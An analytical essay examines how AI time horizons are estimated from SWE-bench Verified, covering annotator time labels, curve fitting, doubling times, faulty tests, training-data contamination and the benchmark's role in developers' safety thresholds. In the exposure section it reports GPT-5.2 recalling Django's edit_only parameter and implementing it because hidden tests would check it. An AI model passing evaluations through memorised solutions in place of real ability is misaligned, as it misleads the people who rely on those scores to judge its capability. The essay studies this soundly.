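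The correlation between forecast and reported time was 0.59 for issues without AI and 0.64 for issues with it, so the forecasts account for only about 35% and 41% of the variation in the times. The forecasts are still useful, since developers could usually tell a long job from a short one, but they were often wrong about particular jobs.

Even these figures may overstate the forecasts' accuracy. The developers deliberately dropped 24 issues, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. The forecasts for those 11 were probably among the worst, but there are no completion times to compare them with. The recorded times themselves seem reliable. The developers reported their own times, but the researchers found nearly the same effect of AI when they used the length of screen recordings instead.

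These correlations don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall, and the errors don't all go in one direction. In one issue from the trial, a function that splits text into sentences returned a separate sentence for every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer expected to need an hour without AI, and needed 24 minutes.

The developers in the trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, even after doing the work. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20%, but AI had increased their time by 19%. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified did not do the tasks. They had read the solutions, which the developers could not have done, but they knew much less about the code. There is little reason to expect their estimates for single tasks to be more accurate than the developers' forecasts.

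### What research on estimation predicts

Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* found that expert judgement is the usual way to estimate software projects. OpenAI's method was therefore conventional, and research on expert estimates gives some idea of what errors to expect.

The best-known error in estimating software work is optimism. Reviews of software projects up to 2003 found that projects exceeded their estimated effort by 30 to 40% on average. An error of this size could not explain METR's timings, because a task estimated at 10 minutes would still take only 14 minutes if it ran 40% over, and would stay in the same bucket.

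Estimators are also overconfident. An article on software estimation from InfoQ, a site for software developers, reports that when people give a range meant to contain the true effort 90% of the time, it is systematically too narrow, and recommends basing the range on how wrong earlier estimates were. The finding does not apply exactly to OpenAI's annotators, who chose among fixed ranges and did not have to be 90% sure. But it suggests that many tasks would fall outside their assigned range if someone timed them, even if the estimates were right on average.

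The research does not predict the pattern METR found for small tasks, which annotators greatly underestimated while estimating long tasks accurately. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting from 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less than two minutes and to underestimate longer ones. Almost any programming task takes more than two minutes, so a literal reading suggests that annotators would underestimate all of them, including the long ones. If a task's length relative to others in the set is what matters, annotators should have overestimated the shortest bucket.

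Roy and Christenfeld found the same pattern whether people were predicting how long a task would take or remembering how long one had taken. Doing a task therefore does not reliably correct the error, so reading its solution may not either. But the annotators had only read the solutions, while Roy and Christenfeld's participants had done the tasks, so the experiment does not show how large hindsight bias is in the benchmark's labels.

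METR's sampling of tasks by estimated length may explain part of the pattern, even if the annotators were unbiased. There is no bucket below the one for tasks under 15 minutes, so any task put there by mistake must really take longer. In the bucket from 1 to 4 hours, mistakes can go either way and partly cancel out. Annotators whose errors were completely random would therefore still appear to underestimate the shortest tasks. The size of this effect depends on how often they chose the wrong bucket, and six timings are too few to estimate that.

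### Which errors affect short tasks most

Some of these errors change all the times by about the same factor. If METR's baseliners work twice as fast as ordinary engineers, a task measured at 10 minutes would take an ordinary engineer 20 minutes, and one measured at two hours would take four. The effect would be roughly the same if annotators were generally optimistic, or if all the estimates were read as times for a slower or faster kind of engineer. Such an error changes every model's time horizon by the same factor and leaves the rate of progress unchanged.

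Time spent learning the code has a different effect because it adds minutes to a task. An extra half hour makes a 5-minute task seven times as long, but lengthens a three-hour task by only a sixth. Reading instructions and working out how to submit have the same effect on a smaller scale. Mistakenly placing tasks in the lowest bucket also makes short tasks look shorter than they are. These errors change the relative lengths of tasks, so they also affect doubling times, the time it takes for the best models' horizons to double.

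Hindsight probably distorts the estimates mainly for short tasks. It matters most for bugs that are hard to find but need only a small fix, and annotators who judged by the size of the patch would have put many of these in the shortest bucket. Long tasks can also involve long searches, but more of their time goes into writing code that the annotator can see in the patch.

The measured times for long tasks may themselves be too low. In its main collection, METR averages only the successful attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts at its longer tasks succeed. This average leaves out people who would have needed the longest, so METR expects its lengths for long tasks to be too low. If METR treated the SWE-bench Verified tasks the same way, the estimates for the two long tasks may also be somewhat too low, even though they closely match the measured times.

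The annotators' labels probably understate a newcomer's time most for the shortest tasks. The size of the error is too uncertain to justify multiplying those labels by eight, and multiplying all the labels by one factor would overestimate the time for long tasks. Timing newcomers on several tasks in a row from the same project would help separate the causes of the error. If the main cause is the time it takes to learn the code, newcomers should be much slower than the estimates on the first task and close to them by the fifth. If it is the annotators' hindsight, newcomers should overrun the estimates on the later tasks too.

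## How the estimates are turned into a time horizon

To calculate time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, METR based each task's length in minutes on OpenAI's time estimates and took each model's results from the benchmark's official repository of agent runs. It then fitted a curve to each model's results to find the model's 50% horizon, and drew a line through the horizons to find how quickly they were growing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses this calculation to check the trend METR had found with its own tasks. The SWE-bench Verified trend was much faster, and how the calculation uses the time estimates may explain much of the difference.

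### From a time bucket to a number of minutes

Fitting the curve requires a single length for each task, but each bucket is a range, so METR used the geometric mean of the bucket's limits, which is the square root of their product. For 15 minutes to 1 hour, this is √(15 × 60) = 30 minutes, twice the lower limit and half the upper. For 1 to 4 hours, it is 120 minutes. The geometric mean is a natural midpoint because the rest of the calculation also works with ratios of times.

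The shortest bucket has no lower limit and the longest has no upper limit, so METR had to assume them. It set the upper limit at 16 hours, which gives an estimate of 480 minutes for tasks over four hours. METR says this bucket hardly affects the results because it has only three tasks. Its 3.9-minute estimate for the shortest bucket uses a lower limit of 1 minute. This assumption matters more because it affects the estimated length of 194 tasks. A lower limit of 5 minutes would raise the estimate to 8.7 minutes.

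Every task in a bucket gets the same length, so the 500 tasks have only four different lengths. Of these tasks, 455 count as either 3.9 or 30 minutes.

### The curve for one model

METR assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the task's length in this way:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, both in minutes. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0) = 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

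With base-2 logarithms, log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 comparison of benchmarks, gives an average slope of about 0.6 in these units on METR's own tasks. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure (the ratio of failures to successes) by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

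Suppose a model has a horizon of 30 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 120-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so log h − log t is −2. Multiplying by the slope gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) = 1/(1 + e^1.2) = 0.23, so the model should solve about 23% of such tasks. The table gives the same calculation for all four buckets.

| Time bucket | Length used | Doublings below or above the horizon | Predicted success |
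|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 2.95 below | 85% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 above | 23% |
| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | 4 above | 8% |

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. The function σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is 1.39. At a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is therefore 2.3 halvings of task length below the 50% horizon, which makes it about a fifth as long, or 6 minutes for this model. METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons on its own tasks.

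A predicted success rate of 50% can cover a mix of tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that makes the model's actual successes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble many others. On SWE-bench Verified, it treats each software project as a family of tasks and divides the weight of each task by the square root of the family's size. If a project supplies 225 tasks, each has a weight of 1/15, and together they count as much as 15 tasks from projects that supply one each. Without this weighting,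 Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks, would dominate the fit. Because of the weights, two agents with the same score can have different horizons.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). The penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, making progress look faster than it was. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons on METR's own tasks by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The SWE-bench Verified result predates the correction, but an effect of that size would explain only a small part of its fast trend.

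### The trend across models

The last step is a linear regression of the horizons on the models' release dates:

log h = a + b × d

Here d is the release date in days, a is a constant and b is the growth rate. With base-2 logarithms, b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days.

On SWE-bench Verified, METR found that the time horizon doubled about every 70 days for models released from late 2023 through 2024. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time was 143 days for 2024 models and 207 days for all the leading models since 2019. METR published these figures in 2025, and better models have long since replaced those used for the 70-day estimate. The table shows the six models METR compared, in order of release.

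| Model | Released | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.56 | 1.18 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.42 | 0.83 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.17 | 5.96 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18.22 | 5.91 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 28.98 | 16.88 | 1.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.21 | 51.21 | 0.8 |

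Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the six SWE-bench Verified horizons reproduces the 70-day doubling time. Fitting one to the same models' horizons on METR's tasks gives about 155 days, so the two trends would differ even if METR had used the same models for both.

The first two horizons on SWE-bench Verified are less reliable than the others because they come from extending the curve beyond the data. Both are shorter than 3.9 minutes, the shortest length METR gave to any task. The fast trend does not depend on them, though, because a line through the other four models also gives a doubling time of about 70 days.

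### Why the trend may be too steep

METR attributes the difference to its finding that the annotators underestimated the time for easy tasks more than for long ones. A weak model solves mainly tasks from the shortest bucket, so its horizon depends heavily on the length METR assigns to those tasks. If they take newcomers about half an hour, the weak model's horizon is several times too short. A stronger model also solves many longer tasks, and its horizon lies in a range where the estimates may be more accurate. The line through the models' horizons then starts too low and rises too steeply.

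The table broadly fits this explanation. The two weakest models have horizons seven to eight times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, which is close to the ratio of the contractors' times to METR's figure for the shortest bucket. But errors in the time estimates can't explain every difference. GPT-4o and the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same horizon on SWE-bench Verified, so the errors should affect them about equally. Yet Claude's horizon is twice as long as GPT-4o's on METR's tasks, so the two sets of tasks must also differ in other ways that affect some models more than others.

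The lengths assigned to the easy tasks could greatly affect the estimated doubling time. With METR's lengths, going from the shortest bucket (3.9 minutes) to the 1 to 4 hour bucket (120 minutes) takes about 4.9 doublings. With the average measured times, 32.9 and 131.6 minutes, it takes 2.0. If the best models' horizon doubles every 70 days under METR's lengths, it takes about 346 days to go from one bucket to the other. With only 2.0 doublings in those 346 days, the doubling time is about 173 days, longer than the 143 days on METR's own tasks.

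This calculation is only illustrative, because the figure for the shortest bucket comes from just four timed tasks. At the low end of its 95% interval, 6 minutes, the doubling time would be about 78 days. At the high end, 3 hours, tasks in the shortest bucket would take longer than those estimated at 1 to 4 hours, so the calculation would make no sense. Raising METR's assumed lower limit from 1 minute to 5 would alone lengthen the doubling time from 70 to about 91 days.

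The correction also raises the shortest bucket to 32.9 minutes, slightly longer than the 30 minutes METR uses for the next bucket. That bucket covers tasks estimated at 15 minutes to 1 hour and has no measured times. This order is implausible because solutions in the second bucket change almost three times as many lines on average. More likely, newcomers need longer than estimated for both. If they spent an extra half hour on every task, the typical lengths of the three shorter buckets would be 34, 60 and 150 minutes, which keeps them in order, and the doubling time would be about 161 days.

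### Inferring a horizon from an overall score

Fitting these curves requires each model's result on every task, but many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to find both h and β. For its July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, METR therefore assumed a slope (β) of 0.6, the average on its own tasks. It then searched for the horizon (h) at which the average predicted success over all tasks equals the model's overall score.

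In the table of predictions above, a model with a 30-minute horizon should solve 85% of the shortest tasks, which make up 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and 50% of the tasks in the next bucket, which make up 52.2%. With the two longer buckets included, its predicted score is 61%. Working backwards, a model that scores 61% gets a horizon of 30 minutes. GPT-4o's score of 33.2% gives a horizon of 5.7 minutes, close to the 5.96 minutes that METR calculated from individual tasks.

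The choice of scaffold can also affect a model's horizon. With a different scaffold, GPT-4o scored 23%, which doubles its horizon to 2.8 minutes. At METR's rate of growth, a doubling takes 70 days. The official repository contains runs with many scaffolds, so improvements in scaffolds may account for part of the 70-day trend.

METR warns that the second method can produce large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. The next table illustrates this with the horizons that two scores on SWE-bench Verified would imply under three different slopes.

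| Overall score | Slope 0.3 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% | 7.6 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.1 hours |

When a model scores 50%, its horizon lies between the two buckets that hold most of the tasks, and the slope makes almost no difference. When a model scores 80%, its horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks, and the slope determines how much longer. METR saw this problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems where the real slope is much steeper than the assumed 0.6. OpenAI's o4-mini scored high there, so METR's method gave it a horizon that was much too long, which made the estimated trend too steep.

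When METR has results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, it also estimates the slope, which lets it check whether task length predicts success. If more than half of the models on a benchmark have a slope below 0.25, METR leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis. At 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, so a model with a 30-minute horizon would solve 68% of 3.9-minute tasks and 38% of 120-minute tasks. Success on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, is so weakly related to video length that METR gives no horizon for it. METR can't apply this rule when it has only overall scores, because it then has to assume the slope.

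METR also calculated doubling times only for the period in which horizons were between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of a benchmark's task lengths. This keeps the most extreme extrapolations out of the trend, but a wrong slope can still distort the remaining estimates.

### Which errors change the trend

One defence of time horizons is that errors in task lengths change the horizons' level but not their growth rate. This is true if every length is wrong by the same factor. Suppose all the tasks take twice as long as their labels. Doubling both the task length t and the horizon h leaves log h − log t unchanged, so the curve fits the results equally well, with the same slope and a horizon twice as long. The line through the horizons moves up by one doubling but doesn't get steeper.

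An error of this kind has a limited effect on forecasts. As an example, METR extrapolates from o1's 39-minute horizon to one month of work (167 hours). This takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's real horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling time, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

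The defence fails when the error depends on a task's length. Suppose a task labelled as taking time t really takes c × t^α, where c and α are constants and α is less than 1, so the labels are too low for short tasks relative to long ones. A horizon of h calculated from the labels then becomes c × h^α after correction. This multiplies the differences between the logarithms of the horizons by α, so the doubling time becomes 1/α times as long. METR's timings of the short and long tasks correspond to an α of about 0.40. Dividing the 70-day doubling time by 0.40 gives 175 days, which matches the 173 days calculated above apart from rounding.

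This error would not show up in the fit, because with the corrected lengths, a slope of β/α produces exactly the same prediction for every task. Even a perfect fit to a model's results is therefore not evidence that the task lengths are right.

METR has a stronger argument for the trend on its own tasks. In a post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) argues that even an error that varies with length would not change the doubling time much, because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the timings from SWE-bench Verified showed a similar error across that whole range, it would remove 2.9 doublings and lengthen the doubling time by about 28%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same error removes 2.9 of only 4.9 doublings and makes the doubling time about two and a half times as long.

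The wide range of task lengths does less to protect a short-term trend from errors in the time estimates. METR relies on estimates for most of the longer tasks because people have not successfully completed them under timed conditions. In METR's post, Tom Cunningham, who works there, objects that if METR has systematically misjudged the lengths of these tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Recent models' horizons all lie near the long end of the range, so accurate times for tasks of a few seconds would not correct such errors.

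Random errors can also affect the trend, even if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low. When annotators put some long tasks in a short bucket and some short tasks in a long one, the buckets become more alike, so a model's success rate falls less from one bucket to the next and the fitted slope is too flat. As with METR's mistaken penalty, this pushes the horizons of weak models down and those of strong models up. In METR's sensitivity analysis, adding random errors to the lengths of its own tasks had little effect on the trend, again because the lengths vary so widely.

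Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified vary much less, with a standard deviation of 1.7 doublings. When METR compared estimates with measured times for some of its own tasks, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four, which corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings. If OpenAI's annotators made errors this large, the errors would be almost as large as the differences between the tasks. The annotators may have been more accurate because they had seen the solutions.

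### Inferring task lengths from the models' results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates task lengths without using the annotators' labels. It applies item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from their right and wrong answers, treating tasks as the questions and AI models as the students. On METR's 170 tasks, each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a human time about 2.26 times as long. *BRIDGE* uses this relationship to predict human times for SWE-bench Verified from the models' results alone.

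The predicted times rise from each bucket to the next, and their medians roughly match the annotators' ranges. This is some evidence against an eightfold correction to the shortest bucket. METR's times come mostly from newcomers, so if newcomers needed half an hour for these tasks, the predictions should be well above 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues also found that horizons double about every six months, which is much closer to METR's long-run trend than to 70 days. But they combined several benchmarks and calibrated the scale with METR's human times, so their agreement with METR's trend is only partly independent.

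The method also assumes that tasks that are equally hard for models take people equally long, whichever benchmark they come from. This may not hold for SWE-bench Verified if models learned about its projects in training. The method would then predict a short human time for a bug that models fix easily, even if a newcomer needed an hour. The predictions could therefore match the annotators' labels even if both are too low for someone new to the code.

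## What a near-perfect score says about task length

Annotators estimated that 455 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would take an hour or less. An agent can therefore score up to 91% without solving any task they expected to take longer. This limit comes from counting the labels, so it requires no curve and no assumption about how long the tasks really take.

To score above 91%, an agent has to solve some of the 45 longer tasks. A score of 95% means 475 solved tasks, which must include at least 20 of the 45, or 44%. Each further percentage point raises that minimum by five, so the 97.0% that Vals AI measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 means it solved at least 30. An agent solves only the minimum number of long tasks if it solves every short one. Opus 5 failed some short tasks and solved 41 of the 45 long ones.

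Of the 45 tasks estimated to take more than an hour, 42 have estimates of one to four hours. The other three, estimated at over four hours, are worth 0.6 percentage points together, so an agent could fail all three and still score 99.4%. In Vals AI's ranking, Claude Opus 5 leads the runner-up, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, by the same 0.6 points.

### One score, several horizons

Unlike counting, converting a score into a time horizon uses METR's curve to extrapolate to tasks longer than those in the benchmark. The next table gives the overall scores that the curve predicts for several horizons and slopes, with METR's average slope in the middle column. These scores are illustrative, not measurements of any model.

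| 50% time horizon | Score at slope 0.3 | Score at slope 0.6 | Score at slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 72% | 79% |
| 2 hours | 70% | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| 16 hours | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 32 hours | 88% | 98% | nearly 100% |

A score of 88 or 89% fits a horizon of 2 hours, 4 hours or 32 hours, depending on the slope.

Even if the slope were known to be 0.6, long horizons would be hard to tell apart. A model with a horizon of 32 hours (four working days) would solve only nine more tasks than one with a horizon of 16 hours (two working days). About six of those nine tasks have estimates of an hour or less, so the evidence that a model can handle four days of work instead of two would consist mostly of small bug fixes.

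The leading models differ by even fewer tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, or four fewer tasks. At a slope of 0.6, those scores correspond to horizons of about 24 and 18 hours. If the 500 tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 97% has a standard error of 0.8 points, as large as the difference between the two scores. With a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.6, Claude Opus 5's horizon would be 6.4 hours.

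The scaffold can matter more than this. Vals AI tested GPT-5.5 with two scaffolds. The model scored 82.6% with a minimal one that gives every model just a command line, and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. At a slope of 0.6, those scores correspond to horizons of about two and a quarter hours and 80 minutes.

### How faulty tests hide ability

The curve approaches 100% as the horizon grows, which implies that a good enough model could solve every task. This is wrong for a benchmark with faulty tasks, and two groups have tried to find out how many of the tasks are faulty.

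Brand and Denain looked at the five best entries on the public leaderboard in 2025 and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They inspected 40 of these for unclear issues or overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, the invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. If the rate were the same among tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved, the total would be 10%. Their overall estimate was 5 to 10%. Epoch AI, which published their analysis, still cites this range on its benchmark page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

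In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the issue did not specify. The remaining seven had other faults.

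One of the overly narrow tests is for pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. The task is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution happened to include a new function called get_annotation. Their test file imports it by name, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails before any tests run.

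One sympy task is based on a pull request in which the developers fixed three separate issues with the same function, but the task description includes only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if none of the other 362 tasks is faulty, the 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate. Different standards are unlikely to explain the gap, since Brand and Denain were deliberately strict to get an upper bound. OpenAI used more reviewers for each task, and more reviewers will find more faults.

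The benchmark scores a correct solution that fails a faulty test the same way as a failure on a task that was too long for the model. It then understates what the model can do, and near the top of the scale a small error has a large effect. At a slope of 0.6, a score of 93% corresponds to a horizon of 8 hours if every task is solvable, 16 hours if 3% of the tasks are impossible, and 32 hours if 5% are. Brand and Denain's range of 5 to 10% is wide enough to make a horizon calculated from such a score almost meaningless.

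### How exposure in training inflates it

Models can also pass because they have already seen the solution. Brand and Denain point out that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so their solutions have had plenty of time to end up in training data.

OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and that it would implement the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

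OpenAI then tested for exposure more broadly. It had GPT-5 question three models (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task over 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to reproduce the task or its solution. GPT-5 was given both, so a second model checked that its questions had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the exact pattern that the fix introduced for validating usernames. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word.

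This shows that the models had seen at least some of the tasks, but not how much this exposure raised their scores. OpenAI published examples of strong recall but didn't say how many tasks they represent, and a model that can recite a fix when prompted for it may not have needed that memory to solve the task. The examples also involve changes of only a few lines, so they don't show that a model can remember a long solution, although the edit_only case suggests that remembering a single name may be enough.

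Scores since the audit show roughly how large the problem is. OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%. By September 2026, 17 of the 88 results that Vals AI listed were above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones if Vals AI used the same tests that OpenAI audited.

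Some of these tasks must be more solvable than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of them some of the time, and a model can guess a name like get_annotation by following a project's naming habits. But guessing seems unlikely to account for 67 tasks. Knowledge of the original solutions is a more plausible explanation for at least part of the rise from 81% to 97%, and that part does not reflect an ability to do longer work.

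Faulty tests lower the score and exposure raises it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Faulty tests also increase the advantage of exposure, because a model that has seen the solution can pass a faulty test that an equally able model that hasn't seen it would fail. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but has since audited that benchmark for faults too.

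### Whether longer tasks are still harder

Vals AI breaks down all 88 of its results by time bucket, so readers can check whether models still do worse on tasks with longer estimates. The table shows nine of these results, all with the same minimal scaffold. The last column covers only three tasks.

| Model | Overall | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
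| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | 96% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

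Most models succeed less often on tasks with longer time estimates. GPT-5 solved 84% of the shortest tasks and 26% of those estimated at one to four hours. The annotators evidently captured something that makes tasks harder for models as well as longer for people, even if the times they gave were wrong.

Among the best models, this relationship has almost disappeared. The seven models that score 95% or more solve, on average, 96.9% of tasks under 15 minutes, 95.3% of tasks from 15 minutes to an hour, and 94.6% of tasks from one to four hours. The 2.3-point difference between the shortest tasks and the one-to-four-hour tasks is less than the 2.4 points that a single task counts for in the one-to-four-hour group. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better on the one-to-four-hour tasks than on the shortest ones.

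Dividing the difference in the log-odds of success between those two buckets by the 4.95 doublings between their typical lengths gives a rough slope. The slope is about 0.5 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, close to the 0.6 that METR assumes, and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the seven best models have slopes below 0.25, METR's cut-off for a meaningful horizon.

METR had seen the same thing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Weaker models succeeded less often on questions that take people longer, but the best models did hardly any worse on them. METR concluded that it could not measure the best models' horizons robustly, and left some of those models out of its trend. By the same standard, most of the top models on SWE-bench Verified should not be given a horizon based on it.

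The flat results have at least three possible explanations. The simplest is that the models can now easily do a few hours of this kind of work, and the remaining failures come mostly from faulty tasks, which can be of any length. If 3% of the tasks in every bucket are impossible, a model with a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 128 hours would solve 97%, 96% and 94% of the tasks in the three shorter buckets, close to what the seven models achieve.

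That does not justify believing in a horizon of 128 hours, or 16 working days. If no tasks are assumed to be impossible, the seven models' average score of 95.9% gives a horizon of about 16 hours, though the curve then fits the buckets worse because it predicts 86% for tasks of one to four hours. Assuming that 15 tasks are impossible therefore raises the estimated horizon eightfold, in a benchmark where only three tasks have estimates over four hours.

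Exposure would also flatten the results across task lengths. A long bug fix takes an engineer a long time partly because the engineer has to find the cause and choose a solution. A model that has memorized the solution can skip both steps, so its success depends much more on how well it has memorized the fix than on how long the work would take a person. But exposure can't be the whole explanation. Earlier models could also have learned these old, public projects in training, and GPT-5 still failed about three quarters of the one-to-four-hour tasks. Either the newer models have memorized far more or they have become much better at the work, and the results by bucket don't show which.

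A third reason for caution is that only 42 of the tasks are long. Claude Opus 5's 90% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 100% on them differ by four tasks. An agent that solves all 42 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7% on tasks of this kind (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The success rate could therefore fall by several percentage points as tasks get longer, and one model's results might not show it.

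In 2025, when the leading scores were far lower, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own. The results by bucket still support that claim for tasks estimated to take up to about four hours, though the models probably know these repositories. They provide almost no evidence either way about longer tasks.

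### The long tasks as a safety test

AI developers have used the benchmark, and its few long tasks in particular, to judge whether a model is capable enough to need stricter safeguards. OpenAI originally created SWE-bench Verified for this purpose under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The ability to complete software engineering tasks independently was a key part of the "Medium" level in the framework's Model Autonomy risk category. OpenAI warned at the time that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of that level and that other evaluations had to supplement it.

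Anthropic used the long tasks to test for a checkpoint in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. The checkpoint is the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic aimed to meet, or nearly meet, its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for a model's weights, by the time a model reached this point. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on safety tests published with the models, Anthropic used two evaluations for the checkpoint. One was a "hard subset" of SWE-bench Verified, made up of tasks estimated to take more than an hour. The other was a METR task about removing near-duplicate lines from a file.

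A model reached the threshold on the hard subset if it solved more than half of the tasks on average over ten runs. The results for four models follow.

| Model | Tasks in the subset | Average number solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 15.4 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 16.6 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 21.7 | 48% |

The subset grew from 42 tasks to 45, probably because three tasks did not run properly at first. Epoch AI notes that developers often left out such tasks and that Anthropic later repaired them and used all 500 tasks.

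Both Claude 4 models passed the threshold on METR's task, so Anthropic declared the task saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the ability to do a wide range of 2 to 8 hour tasks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists the hard subset as the only evaluation for this checkpoint. The subset consists of 45 bug reports and requests from public Python projects.

Those tasks are a poor match for the question. The annotators expected 42 of them to take one to four hours, so some probably take less than the two-hour minimum of Anthropic's range. Only three of the tasks are clearly in the upper half of that range. The estimates are for an experienced engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, while Anthropic's threshold refers to an entry-level engineer at the company. Anthropic also wanted to know whether a model could *reliably* complete a majority of such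 tasks, and a model that solved every task in six runs out of ten would pass the test without being reliable at any of them.

The mismatch matters less when a model fails. A model that can't solve half of these well-specified tasks probably can't do a wide range of longer and vaguer ones. Failing is therefore reasonable evidence that the model is below the checkpoint, while passing is much weaker evidence that it has reached it.

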